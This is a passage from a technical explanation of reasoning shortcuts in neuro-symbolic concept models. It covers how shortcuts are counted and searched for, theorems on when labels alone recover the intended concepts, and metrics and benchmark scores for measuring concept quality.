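The next step is to turn the training data into a logical formula over these entries. The sum 4 + 5 = 9 becomes the condition that 4 is read as 0 and 5 as 9, or 4 as 1 and 5 as 8, and so on for all ten possibilities. Joining the conditions for all the training combinations with "and" gives a formula whose solutions are exactly the fitting maps. For the two-sum task, four rows of ten entries give 40 yes-or-no variables with about a trillion possible settings, of which 60 satisfy the formula.

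Counting the solutions of a logical formula is known as #SAT, and it can be extremely slow for large formulas. countrss passes the formula to ApproxMC, an existing program that estimates the number of solutions. ApproxMC adds random conditions that each rule out about half of the remaining solutions. When few enough are left to list one by one, it counts them and doubles the count once for each condition added. If 50 solutions remain after ten conditions, the estimate is $50 \times 2^{10} = 51{,}200$. ApproxMC repeats this with new random conditions and takes the median of the estimates.

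The user sets a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the estimate lies between the true count divided by $1 + \varepsilon$ and the true count multiplied by $1 + \varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.8$ and $\delta = 0.2$, a true count of 10,000 gives an estimate between about 5,600 and 18,000 at least four times in five. This is rough, but accurate enough to tell whether a task has a handful of shortcuts or millions. ApproxMC lists every solution when there are few and uses random conditions only when there are more, so the error doesn't affect whether the count is zero.

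The assumption of disentanglement matters more. It keeps the matrices small. If each output depends only on its own concept, driving scenes with 21 yes-or-no concepts need 21 two-by-two matrices. A single matrix for whole combinations would have $2^{21}$ rows, over two million, and as many columns. But the assumption also excludes every map in which one concept affects the output for another. The count for the two-concept driving rule is zero, but it leaves out the extractor that reads pedestrians as red lights. A zero from countrss is therefore reliable only if the network processes the concepts separately.

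### Shortcuts as solutions of a constraint problem

A builder can check whether a task has any shortcuts, without estimating how many, by searching for a single fitting map other than the identity. If an exhaustive search finds none, the task has no shortcuts among the maps searched. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) develops this approach. It treats the readings as unknowns and the training data as constraints on them, so any solution other than the intended one is a shortcut.

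Takemura and colleagues open with an example in which a classifier distinguishes the digits 0 to 3. The only clues are that the readings of 0 and 3 add up to 3, and that the readings of 1 and 2 do too. They mostly consider one-to-one maps, in which no two digits get the same reading. Eight such maps fit the clues, because 0 and 3 can be read as either 0 and 3 or 1 and 2, in either order, and the digits 1 and 2 can then take the remaining two values in either order. Only one of the eight maps reads every digit correctly, so the other seven are shortcuts.

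These shortcuts come from symmetries, which are rearrangements of the concept values that turn every solution into another solution. Exchanging the readings 1 and 2 is a symmetry because it changes neither sum. This suggests a quick test, which Takemura and colleagues call discrimination. A task passes if exchanging any two values in any valid map breaks a constraint. Any task with a single valid one-to-one map must pass, because an exchange would produce a different map, which couldn't be valid.

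Passing the test doesn't prove that the map is unique, though. Suppose there are three readings, for 0, 1 and 2, and the rules say only that each reading is one more than the last, with 0 following 2. The intended solution is (0, 1, 2), but (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) also work. Swapping any two values in any of these solutions breaks a rule, so the task passes. The test misses the two shortcuts because they differ from the intended solution by a rotation of all three values, not a swap of two.

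A task can have shortcuts even if its constraints link all the concepts together. The four-digit example fell into two unconnected halves, but the constraints in the rotation example form a connected chain and still allow a shortcut. Unconnected constraints also don't always leave a shortcut. The benchmark task MNIST-Half has the sums 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The first two share no digit with the last two, yet only a single one-to-one map fits. Takemura and colleagues leave open the problem of finding a simple structural condition that guarantees a unique map, which is why they use search instead.

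### What the answer-set check can certify

The search uses answer set programming, in which the user states what a solution must satisfy and a solver finds all the solutions. The builder declares the unknown readings and their possible values, and requires each reading to take exactly one value. An optional condition makes the map one-to-one. Each training constraint becomes a rule that excludes any solution violating it. For the first clue above, the rule excludes any solution in which the readings of 0 and 3 don't sum to 3.

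The procedure first checks that the intended map satisfies all the constraints. If it doesn't, the rules or the data contain an error. The procedure then excludes the intended map and uses the solver to search for others. If there are none, it certifies the task as shortcut-free. Otherwise it lists them, which is more useful than a count because the builder can see which concepts the shortcuts confuse.

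Takemura and colleagues ran this on eight tasks based on rsbench. They stopped the solver after 10,000 solutions.

| Task | Unknowns | Shortcuts, any map | Shortcuts, one-to-one maps only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| CLE4EVR | 8 | 10,000 or more | 5,759 |
| Kandinsky (reduced) | 8 | 10,000 or more | 3,455 |
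| BDD-OIA | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more |
| SDD-OIA | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more |

In MNIST-Math, the model must predict the results of a system of equations over digits. In Kandinsky, it must decide whether pictures of coloured shapes follow the same pattern. SDD-OIA is a computer-generated version of the driving task.

Some of these figures are easy to check. The one shortcut for XOR is the inversion found above. MNIST-EvenOdd uses the same four sums of even digits as the two-task addition sequence from the continual-learning experiments. In these sums, 4 can be read as any digit from 4 to 9, and each choice determines the readings of the other four even digits, so there are six solutions. The odd digits also have six, so $6 \times 6 = 36$ maps fit. One is the correct map and the other 35 are shortcuts, which matches the solver's count. The 2023 paper by Marconato and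 colleagues gives $7 \times 7$ for the same equations. This looks like a mistake, because the paper excludes reading 8 as 3, which satisfies the equations, and allows reading it as 2 or 9, which does not.

The difference between the last two columns shows the main weakness of the certificate. MNIST-Half passes if the map has to be one-to-one, but has two shortcuts otherwise. In one, the network reads 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3, which gives the right sums because 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 + 3 = 6. Ordinary training on labels doesn't stop a network from reading two digits as the same one, and concept collapse on BDD-OIA shows that networks merge concepts in practice.

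With its odd digits fixed, the two-task sequence has five shortcuts, and each gives at least two digits the same reading. A check restricted to one-to-one maps would therefore have certified the sequence as shortcut-free, although the trained models usually learned a shortcut. Takemura and colleagues support checks with and without this restriction and report results for both. The unrestricted check is the right one for certifying an ordinary classifier, and none of the eight tasks passes it.

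The check also can't find shortcuts in which the reading of an object depends on what else is in the image, because each unknown has a single value for all images. The same limitation applies to countrss.

The solver's speed is harder to judge than the paper suggests. Every run took under 0.6 seconds, even with 21 unknowns, but on the large tasks the solver was collecting only the first 10,000 of many solutions, which is easy. Proving that no solution exists is the slow part, and the solver did this only on tasks with four or five unknowns. Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether a task is shortcut-free is coNP-complete. This means that a shortcut is quick to verify once found, but no known method can always confirm in reasonable time that a task has none.

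They also argue that their approach scales better than countrss, which they say lists every possible combination of true concepts. The full Kandinsky task has 18 three-valued concepts, which would give about 387 million combinations. However, they reduced their own version of the task to eight concepts and described it with two hand-made examples, so the two methods aren't compared on the same problem. They described each driving task with eight hand-made examples. Using fewer examples can only add solutions, so the driving counts may be too high for the real training set, although a count of zero would still have been valid.

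When the solver finds shortcuts, a second procedure removes them by fixing readings at their intended values, one at a time. In the four-digit example, fixing the reading of 1 reduces the eight maps to two, and also fixing the reading of 0 leaves only the intended map. Fixing one or two readings was enough for each of the MNIST tasks, even without the one-to-one condition. BDD-OIA required fixing all 21 of its unknowns, and the reduced Kandinsky task all eight, which amounts to writing out the whole answer.

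On SDD-OIA the repair failed even with 100 rounds allowed. Takemura and colleagues link this to the difficulty of finding the smallest set of pins, but that can't be the full explanation. Each round pins a reading that was still free, so 21 rounds should finish any task with 21 unknowns. The fault probably lies in the implementation. Pins are also easy to add only inside the solver. To make a network obey one, the builder has to show it images labelled for that concept.

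## When training on labels is guaranteed to recover the concepts

A count of zero shortcuts does not guarantee correct concepts, because the count leaves out extractors that split probability between several concept values and training that doesn't reach the best fit. Between 2023 and 2025, several groups proved theorems about when labels are enough to recover the concepts. For a network that can learn any mapping from images to concepts, labels are enough only if no two concept combinations share a label, and neither the driving task nor MNIST addition meets that condition. The more useful guarantees apply to networks that process each object separately.

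### Why more data does not help

The usual training objective, maximum likelihood, selects the extractor that makes the correct labels most probable. With clean labels, the best an extractor can do is give the correct label of every image a probability of 1. An extractor that predicts the intended concepts achieves this, because the rules derive the right label from the right concepts.

The extractor that reads pedestrians as red lights also reaches the maximum, so more images of the same four scenes can't distinguish it from the correct one.

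The same tie arises whenever the rules give two combinations $c$ and $c'$ the same label and that label occurs in training. The true combination behind the label can't equal both, so at least one of them is a wrong reading that yields the right label. An extractor can switch to that wrong reading for that kind of scene alone without losing any likelihood. More generally, Marconato and colleagues state in their 2026 overview that a predictor reaches maximum likelihood exactly when its label probabilities match the true ones on practically every training image, and that more than one extractor can do this unless the rules give each combination its own label.

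If every combination of concepts had its own label, the proof would fail. A driving dataset could have separate labels for an empty road, a red light, a pedestrian, and a red light with a pedestrian. But annotators choosing among those four labels would in effect be labelling the concepts, so the builder would save no annotation work. A guarantee is useful only if it allows combinations to share labels, which requires that the network not be free to change its output for one kind of scene alone.

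### From no shortcuts to correct concepts

If restricting the network has reduced the count of deterministic shortcuts to zero, an optimal probabilistic predictor can't split its probability between the true combination of concepts and a wrong one. An optimal model gives the correct label probability 1, so every combination that receives any probability must entail that label. Suppose we pick, for each true combination, any one of the combinations to which the model gives some probability. These picks form a deterministic map that fits every training label. With a count of zero, the only such map is the identity, so every pick must be the true combination. Since the picks were arbitrary, the model must give all its probability to the true combination. The same argument works for a shared digit classifier, with one pick per digit.

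Other inference layers don't simply add up probabilities, so they need a further condition. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-Based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, call it extremality. Their identifiability theorem is that if a task has no deterministic shortcuts and the inference layer satisfies extremality, any model that reaches maximum likelihood has the intended concepts. (They prove it for the wider case in which the model also learns its rules.)

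Extremality means that a layer can't be as sure of a label when the extractor is torn between two combinations with different labels as when the extractor is certain. Let $\delta_c$ be the distribution that gives combination $c$ probability 1, and let $\beta(p)_y$ be the probability of label $y$ when the extractor outputs the distribution $p$. For any $c$ and $c'$ with different labels and any $\lambda$ strictly between 0 and 1, the layer must satisfy

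$$\max_y \beta\big(\lambda\,\delta_c + (1-\lambda)\,\delta_{c'}\big)_y \;<\; \max\Big(\max_y \beta(\delta_c)_y,\; \max_y \beta(\delta_{c'})_y\Big)$$

Suppose that for an image of a red light, the extractor gives "red light" probability 0.7 and "neither" probability 0.3. DeepProbLog adds up the probabilities and gets 0.7 for "stop" and 0.3 for "go". Because the probability of "stop" is below 1, training can still improve the fit by moving the remaining 0.3 to the right combination. A layer that kept only the most probable combination would give "stop" a probability of 1. Such a layer violates extremality, and an optimal model that uses it could still have 30% of its probability on a wrong combination.

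Bortolotti and colleagues prove that the condition holds for DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and other probabilistic layers. For a concept bottleneck model, which replaces the rules with a learned linear layer, it holds only when the weights make the label for each combination of concepts nearly certain. According to Marconato and colleagues, it also holds for logic tensor networks whose operators come from a t-norm, the standard family of fuzzy versions of "and". This looks too broad, because Łukasiewicz logic belongs to that family and defines "a or b" as $a + b$ capped at 1. If an extractor splits its probability equally between "neither" and "both", each concept gets a value of 0.5, and "red light or pedestrian" counts as fully true. The product version gives 0.75, which avoids the problem in this case.

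The 2025 preprint states the theorem's condition with ≤, which the discarding layer would satisfy, but its proof uses the strict inequality, as the overview does. That proof also covers only mixtures of the intended map with one other map. For probabilistic predictors, the argument from picks covers mixtures of any number of maps.

### How far concept error can exceed label error

Yang and colleagues studied the gap between concepts and labels in 2024 with the tools of statistical learning theory, which relates a model's average error to its training data. Marconato and colleagues restate the main results in their overview. The analysis starts from knowledge complexity, the average number of concept combinations that the rules exclude once the label is known:

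$$\mathrm{KC} = \sum_{y} p(y)\,\big|\{c : (c,y) \not\models K\}\big|$$

A high value means a label narrows down the concepts a lot. The value reaches its maximum, one less than the number of combinations, only if every label in the training data leaves exactly one possibility.

A stricter driving rule uses three yes-or-no concepts and lets the car go only if there is a green light, no red light and no pedestrian. The label "go" excludes seven of the eight combinations, and "stop" excludes only one. If both labels are equally frequent, the knowledge complexity is 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 1 = 4, out of a maximum of 7.

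This number is a poor way to compare tasks. With two equally frequent labels, it is half the number of combinations, because each combination excluded by one label is compatible with the other. OR and XOR therefore both have a complexity of 2 out of a possible 3, even though a disentangled extractor has no shortcuts under OR and one under XOR. The value also depends on label frequencies. If 90% of the images were labelled "go", the complexity of the stricter driving rule would rise to 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 1 = 6.4, but the set of shortcuts would stay the same. The theorem depends only on whether the value is below the maximum.

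The second quantity is the shortcut risk, which is the concept risk minus the label risk. Each risk is an average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the truth:

$$R_{\text{shortcut}} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(g \mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(y \mid x; K)\big]$$

Suppose an image shows a pedestrian and no red light, and the extractor assigns probability 0.9 to a red light and 0.2 to a pedestrian, as in the first driving example. The probability of "stop" is 0.92, but the true combination has probability only 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The label loss is −ln 0.92 ≈ 0.08 and the concept loss is −ln 0.02 ≈ 3.91, a difference of 3.83. In a probabilistic predictor this difference is never negative, because the probability of the label includes the probability of the true combination.

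Yang and colleagues proved that whenever the knowledge complexity is below its maximum, some extractor has a label risk of zero and an unlimited concept risk. In the driving task, such an extractor gives all its probability to combinations that mean "stop" but almost none to the true combination. If the true combination has a probability of 0.01, the concept loss is 4.6, and if it has a probability of 0.0001, the concept loss is 9.2. The label loss is zero in both cases.

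Even a model with nearly perfect concepts can have an unlimited shortcut risk, because the logarithm makes the average infinite if the model gives zero probability to the truth on any fraction of the images, even one in a thousand. The theorem also shows only that a bad extractor exists for an unrestricted network, not how often training would find it. Yang and colleagues also bounded the risk for restricted networks and limited samples and, according to Takemura and colleagues, showed that abductive learning lowers the risk if its distance measure is well chosen.

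### When one classifier reads every object

The most concrete positive result concerns inputs made of several similar objects, such as a pair of digit images, with one shared classifier that reads each object separately. Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023), in *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision*, found a condition on the rules that is both necessary and sufficient for learning in this setting. The overview calls it k-unambiguity, where $k$ is the number of objects. A rule is k-unambiguous if $k$ copies of one concept value never give the same label as $k$ copies of another:

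$$\beta(c, \dots, c) \neq \beta(c', \dots, c') \quad \text{whenever } c \neq c'$$

Addition passes because doubling different digits gives different sums. Multiplication also passes because different digits have different squares. XOR fails because two 0s and two 1s both give "no". Three-bit XOR passes, which agrees with the earlier count of zero shortcuts for a shared classifier.

Wang and colleagues test only repeated values because they wanted a guarantee for any distribution of objects, including one in which only a single image ever occurs. Every training example then consists of $k$ copies of that image. If some misreading of it gives the same label, the data cannot correct the mistake. Under XOR, for example, a classifier that inverts every bit has a label error of zero and a concept error of 100%.

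For rules that pass, the concept error shrinks along with the label error. Suppose that a randomly drawn object is a 4 that the classifier reads as a 9 with probability $q$. If the two objects in a pair are independent, both are 4s read as 9s with probability $q^2$, and the model answers 18 instead of 8. The label error is therefore at least $q^2$, so $q$ is at most the square root of the label error. With $k$ objects, the same reasoning gives the k-th root. Adding up all the possible misreadings yields

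$$E_C \le A\, E_Y^{1/k}$$

where $E_C$ is the share of objects that the classifier misreads, $E_Y$ is the share of wrong labels, and $A$ is a constant that depends on $k$ and on the number of concept values.

For pairs of digits, there are 90 possible misreadings. The squares of 90 numbers always add up to at least one ninetieth of the square of their sum, so this argument gives a constant of $\sqrt{90}$, or about 9.5. If 1 label in 10,000 is wrong, the classifier misreads fewer than 10% of the digits. If 2% of the labels are wrong, the bound is uninformative because it exceeds 100%.

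Addition has a much better guarantee, because changing one digit always changes the sum. If the classifier misreads each digit with probability $e$, it misreads exactly one of the two with probability $2e(1-e)$, and the sum is then wrong. The label error is therefore at least $2e(1-e)$, so a label error of 1% allows a digit error of at most about 0.5%. (This inequality alone would also permit a digit error above 99%, but the square-root bound excludes that.) Multiplication has no such guarantee, since 0 × 3 and 0 × 7 are both 0.

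Wang and colleagues also derive how many training examples suffice. For a tolerated concept error $\epsilon$ and $m$ possible values per concept, the number grows roughly as $m^{2k-2}/\epsilon^k$. With ten digits and a tolerance of 1%, this factor is a million for pairs ($k=2$) and ten billion for triples ($k=3$). For rules like addition, where changing one object always changes the label, the factor is only $1/\epsilon$, or 100. The full bounds also depend on an unspecified constant and the flexibility of the classifier, so these figures indicate only how fast the requirement grows.

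In their 2025 experiments, Bortolotti and colleagues trained a version of DeepProbLog that reads each digit separately. They trained it on ordinary addition, which meets the condition, and on predicting only whether the sum is odd or even, which doesn't because 0 + 0 and 1 + 1 are both even.

| Task | k-unambiguous | Labels right | Digits right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | yes | 98% | 99% |
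| Whether the sum is odd or even | no | 99% | 47% |

On the parity task, a network can classify every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1 and still predict every label correctly, though it would identify only two of the ten digits correctly. The trained models did better than that on average, but half their digit predictions were still wrong. Processing the objects separately was therefore not enough without a suitable rule.

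### Why two fixed sums are not covered

Addition is k-unambiguous, yet a training set with only 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 leaves a shared classifier with 59 shortcuts. The theorem doesn't cover this case because Wang and colleagues assume that each object in an example is drawn independently from the same distribution. They also assume that the label follows from a known rule.

Under these assumptions, if 2, 3, 4 and 5 all occur, then all 16 ordered pairs of them occur, including 4 + 4 = 8. That sum fixes the reading of 4, and the other three doubles fix the readings of 2, 3 and 5. In the set with two fixed sums, a 4 always comes with a 5, so the objects are not independent and no doubles appear. Without doubles, the step in the proof that squares $q$ fails.

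Marconato and colleagues restate the result as holding for any distribution of the training data, omitting the assumption that the objects are independent. The two fixed sums are a counterexample to that version. The independence assumption is worth checking whenever examples come from real forms, receipts or street scenes, where some objects tend to appear together.

For such datasets, according to the overview, He and Li (2025) use the constraints that the data impose to turn a task into a derived constraint satisfaction problem, much like the one that Takemura and colleagues search for shortcuts. They prove that the task is learnable exactly when this problem has one solution. With the two fixed sums it has 60 solutions, so more data with the same two sums will not make the task learnable.

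Their result also distinguishes harmless from harmful ambiguity, because how much the solutions disagree controls the concept error that remains with unlimited data. In MNIST-Half, the training sums are 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. All three solutions read 0 and 1 correctly, but both shortcuts misread 2, 3 and 4. If the four sums are equally frequent, a network with either shortcut misreads half of the digit images. Someone who needs the network to read only 0s and 1s could still use it.

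### What the guarantees assume

The four results answer different questions, and none of them covers everything that can go wrong in a real project.

| Result | What it requires | What follows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bortolotti and colleagues | no deterministic shortcuts, extremality, unlimited data | correct concepts at the best fit | models that fall short of the best fit |
| Yang and colleagues, unbounded risk | an unrestricted network, a label shared by several combinations | an extractor with perfect labels and unlimited concept risk exists | how often training finds it |
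| Wang and colleagues | one shared classifier, independent objects, a k-unambiguous rule | a bound on concept error and a sufficient number of examples | objects that always appear in fixed pairs |
| He and Li | a derived constraint problem with one solution | the task is learnable | combinations missing from the training data |

None of these theorems guarantees that ordinary training finds the best fit. More than half the runs in the coin experiment found no solution at all, and a proof about optimal models doesn't apply to those runs. The bound on concept error applies to any shared classifier, optimal or not, if the builder knows how often its labels are wrong on new data. But the bound on the number of examples requires a learner that gets every training label right by directly minimising the number of mistakes, which Wang and colleagues note is intractable even for linear classifiers.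 They therefore derive separate error bounds for the semantic loss when it uses only the most probable concept combinations. Including more combinations improves the fit to the training data but increases the number of examples needed.

Marconato and colleagues point out that the statistical results rule out all shortcuts only if the training data contain every combination. When some combinations are missing, a classifier that reads objects separately is safer, because once it has learned to read a digit correctly in one pair, it reads that digit the same way in a new pair. No theory yet combines the analysis of optimal models with the finite-sample bounds.

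All four results also assume that the concepts and rules fully explain the labels. Wang and colleagues can extend their results to rules that give labels at random with known probabilities, but a builder rarely knows how likely annotation errors are. Suppose 1% of the images of an empty road are labeled "stop" by mistake, and nothing in the images distinguishes them. The best fit then gives "stop" a probability of 0.01 on every empty road, and the extractor can achieve this only by giving a probability of 0.01 to hazards that aren't there.

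Incomplete rules do more damage. Suppose a driver stopped for a fallen tree, but the model has no concept for fallen trees. With the intended extractor, the model would find neither a red light nor a pedestrian and give the correct label a probability of zero. An extractor that reads fallen trees as red lights would fit the data better. Maximum likelihood would then favour the wrong concepts, rather than merely fail to distinguish them from the right ones. Before relying on any of these guarantees, a builder should look for training images whose labels the listed concepts cannot explain.

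## Measuring concept quality in a trained model

The label score doesn't show what a trained model's concepts mean. The most direct way to check is to have people annotate the concepts in a sample of test images and compare their annotations with the model's concept predictions.

The sample can be small. If the extractor recognises all of 30 randomly chosen pedestrians, its error rate on pedestrians is below 10% with 95% confidence. Finding the 30 is harder. If 4 in 100 street images show a pedestrian and no red light, an annotator has to look through about 750 images to collect 30 such cases. Searching only the images in which the model predicts a pedestrian would be quicker, but it would leave out the pedestrians the model misses.

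### Accuracy and F1

Concept accuracy is the share of concept predictions that are right, and it can be misleadingly high when a concept is rare. Suppose that of 100 street images, 40 show only a red light, 4 show only a pedestrian, 1 shows both and 55 show neither. The extractor that reads pedestrians as red lights gets the red light right in 96 images. It never detects a pedestrian, but its constant "no" is still right in 95 images. Its average concept accuracy is therefore 95.5%.

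The F1 score avoids this because it ignores the images in which both the model and the annotator say "no":

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ counts the hits, $FP$ the false alarms and $FN$ the misses. The red-light output has 41 hits, 4 false alarms and no misses, so its F1 is 82/86, or 0.95. The pedestrian output has no hits, so its F1 is 0.

The average of the two is 0.48, but some evaluations add up the counts for all concepts before applying the formula, which gives 82/91, or 0.90, for the same model. A single published F1 is therefore hard to interpret, and reporting one score per concept is safer.

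### The confusion matrix and the collapse score

A confusion matrix counts how often the model predicts each combination of concepts for each true combination. This shows which concepts the model confuses with pedestrians, which a score of 0 for pedestrians doesn't show.

| The image shows | Label | Predicted: neither | Predicted: red light | Predicted: pedestrian | Predicted: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
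| neither | go | 55 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a red light | stop | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| a pedestrian | stop | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| both | stop | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Grouping the combinations by label, as here, helps to separate shortcuts from ordinary mistakes. A deterministic shortcut replaces each combination with another that has the same label, so all its errors stay within a group. An error that crosses between groups changes the label, so training on labels could have corrected it. This grouping would help on BDD-OIA, where an action score of 71 left it unclear how many concept errors were ordinary mistakes. Errors within a group can also be ordinary mistakes, such as when a blurred figure looks like a light, but blur is unlikely to put every image in a row into the same wrong column.

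The collapse score summarises how much the model merges. Marconato and colleagues define it as

$$\mathrm{Cls} = 1 - \frac{p}{m}$$

where $m$ is the number of true combinations and $p$ is the number of combinations the model ever predicts. The extractor in the table uses 2 of the 4, so it scores 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. A perfect extractor scores 0, and one that always gave the same answer would score 0.75.

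But a model can score 0 and still have the wrong concepts. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a digit reader that mistakes every 0 for a 1 and every 1 for a 0. It merges no digits, so it scores 0. The driving extractor with the two names swapped also scores 0.

The score can even miss a merge. An extractor might predict "both" for every image with a pedestrian, while classifying some lone red lights as red lights and others as pedestrians. It would predict all four combinations and score 0, while still getting every label right. Rare predictions can also lower the score without making the extractor more useful. If the extractor in the table predicted "pedestrian" for one image in 10,000, its score would fall from 0.5 to 0.25. The sample also has to contain every combination counted in $m$. If no image showed both hazards, a perfect extractor would predict three combinations out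 of four and appear to have collapsed. The score is best read alongside the matrix.

### Testing unseen combinations

A builder can also learn about the concepts from labels alone by testing the model on combinations the training data lacked. MNIST-EvenOdd has a test set for this purpose. Its training data contain eight sums, four with only even digits and four with only odd ones, and the test set pairs even digits with odd ones.

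A shared digit classifier has 35 shortcuts on this task. In each, the classifier misreads all the even digits by a fixed amount, up or down, does the same with all the odd digits, or does both. The next table compares the intended reading with two of the shortcuts, assuming that all digits and pairs are equally common.

| How the classifier reads digits | Training sums right | Mixed sums right | Digits right | Collapse |
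|---|---|---|---|---|
| all correctly | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| even digits off by 5, odd digits correctly | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0.5 |
| all digits off by 5 | 100% | 52% | 0% | 0 |

The classifier in the last row scores 52% because some of its errors cancel. It reads 0 as 5 and 5 as 0, so it still gets 0 + 5 right, but it gets 0 + 1 wrong because it reads it as 5 + 6. The errors cancel in 13 of the 25 ways to pair an even digit with an odd one. Five of the 35 shortcuts get 52% of the mixed sums right, and the other 30 get none. A score near 100% on the mixed pairs would therefore rule out all 35 shortcuts. A score near 50% would be easy to mistake for a sign of a half-trained model that needs more data.

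This test wouldn't help with the driving rule, because all four combinations of red light and pedestrian already occur in training. The builder has to change the rule instead. One way, which requires no retraining, is to apply the ambulance's emergency rule to the concepts predicted for recorded street scenes and compare the result with what an ambulance should have done.

A network that processes both digits together may also do poorly on new combinations because it reads the digits correctly in familiar pairs but wrongly in new ones. To distinguish this from a shortcut learned in training, the builder needs to score concepts separately on familiar and new combinations.

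### Comparing models trained separately

Without concept annotations, the builder can train several models on the same task from different random starting points, keep those with high label accuracy, and compare their concepts. Marconato and colleagues explain that if the task has no shortcuts, all models with an optimal label fit must predict the same concepts. When such models predict different concepts, the labels do not determine the concepts, and at least one of the models has learned a shortcut.

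Marconato and colleagues suggest measuring the disagreement by averaging the concept probabilities of the $r$ models for an image $x$ and computing the entropy of the average:

$$H\Big(\frac{1}{r}\sum_{j=1}^{r} p_j(C \mid x)\Big)$$

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is, and it is zero when one outcome has all the probability. Suppose one model is certain that an image shows a 4 and another that it shows a 9. Averaging their predictions gives 4 and 9 a probability of 0.5 each, for an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69. If both models are certain that another image shows a 3, the entropy for that image is 0. The builder can therefore see which digits are ambiguous without knowing which model is right.

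But the entropy is also 0.69 if both models give 4 and 9 a probability of one half each, perhaps because the handwriting is bad. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual models leaves only their disagreement. The result is still 0.69 when one model gives all its probability to 4 and the other to 9, but it drops to 0 when both are split evenly.

Real models also fall short of the optimum, so some disagreement is normal. On full MNIST addition, a shared classifier with a label error of 1% misreads at most about 0.5% of the digits, so two such models can disagree on at most about 1% of the digits. If they disagreed on 20%, the training data would have to lack some of the pairs that make full addition unambiguous.

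But agreement between models doesn't prove that their concepts are right, because they may all have learned the same shortcut. The risk is higher when one solution is easier to learn than the others. In DeepProbLog's coin experiment, four solutions were about equally likely, so three successful runs would all find the same one only about once in 16 attempts, and it would be a wrong one three times out of four. On the two-task addition sequence, however, most replay methods learned to read 4 as 9, so several runs would probably agree on the wrong digits. Training more models of the same design doesn't help much, because they share the same biases, but some ensemble methods deliberately push their members towards different solutions.

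### rsbench and the scores on it

Concept scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same tasks and metrics. rsbench (Bortolotti et al., NeurIPS 2024) provides both, along with the counting program countrss. Its arithmetic tasks use handwritten digits, such as MNIST-EvenOdd, MNIST-Half and MNIST-Math. In its logic tasks, the model must decide whether digits, coloured shapes or rendered objects satisfy a logical rule, as in XOR, Kandinsky and CLE4EVR. The driving tasks are BDD-OIA and its computer-generated counterpart, SDD-OIA.

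Besides ready-made datasets, the suite has generators for new ones. Because a generator places the digits or objects in each image, the images come with exact concept labels without manual annotation. Users can also choose which combinations appear in training and which to hold back for an out-of-distribution test. They can therefore vary one cause of shortcuts at a time, which a fixed collection of street images doesn't allow.

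Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, put the number of shortcuts in MNIST-EvenOdd at 49, but the eight sums allow only 35. The figure probably repeats the mistaken 7 × 7 from the 2023 paper.

Running the same measurements on a task where shortcuts can't occur helps identify the cause of poor concept scores. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) uses full MNIST addition for this purpose, with 54,000 training pairs covering every combination of digits. If the concept scores are poor there too, the cause is probably the network or its training. The comparison works only for a classifier that processes each digit separately.

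Concept quality is harder to compare across different kinds of model than across runs of the same kind. A neuro-symbolic predictor outputs named concepts, so the metrics apply directly. A concept bottleneck model also outputs concepts, but if it is trained without concept labels, nothing determines which output stands for which concept. A purely neural network outputs only the label, so the tester has to train a small classifier on its internal activations to measure its concepts. This classifier shows whether the activations contain information about pedestrians, for example, but the network may not use that information to decide. Bortolotti and colleagues tested neural and neuro-symbolic models on rsbench and concluded that getting high-quality concepts is far from solved for either kind.

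Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026) report newer scores on two of the tasks in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*. They compared their method, Soft-PNet, with three others on MNIST-EvenOdd and with one of these on Kandinsky, over ten runs each. Soft grounding searches the concept combinations that fit each training label, guided only by the network's own predictions. A variant that keeps several candidate combinations for each example did no better, so the table omits it. Soft-PNet and the prototype version of the semantic loss also use one labelled example of each concept, so their scores aren't comparable with those of models trained on labels alone. The table gives averages and standard deviations, in per cent.

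| Task | Method | Concepts right | Labels right |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd, mixed pairs | soft grounding | 27.3 ± 11.5 | 5.1 ± 4.7 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd, mixed pairs | semantic loss with prototypes | 85.4 ± 17.2 | 73.8 ± 29.8 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd, mixed pairs | Soft-PNet | 96.4 ± 6.3 | 93.0 ± 12.2 |
| Kandinsky | semantic loss with prototypes | 91.5 ± 2.3 | 83.8 ± 3.7 |
| Kandinsky | Soft-PNet | 90.3 ± 2.2 | 81.6 ± 7.4 |

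Galván-López and colleagues describe the result for soft grounding as a reasoning shortcut. It may well be one, since most shortcuts on this task get no mixed sums right. But a badly trained network would also do poorly. Guessing both digits at random gives the right sum for about 7% of mixed pairs, slightly better than the 5.1% in the table. Only the score on the training sums can distinguish the two explanations, because a model with a shortcut would get nearly all of those sums right.

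The large standard deviations matter as much as the averages. The semantic loss averaged 73.8% with a standard deviation of 29.8, so it must have done very well in some runs and badly in others. Galván-López and colleagues attribute this to runs that fell into shortcuts. A builder deploys only one trained model, and an average over ten runs is a poor guide to how that model performs, so concept scores should be computed for each run.

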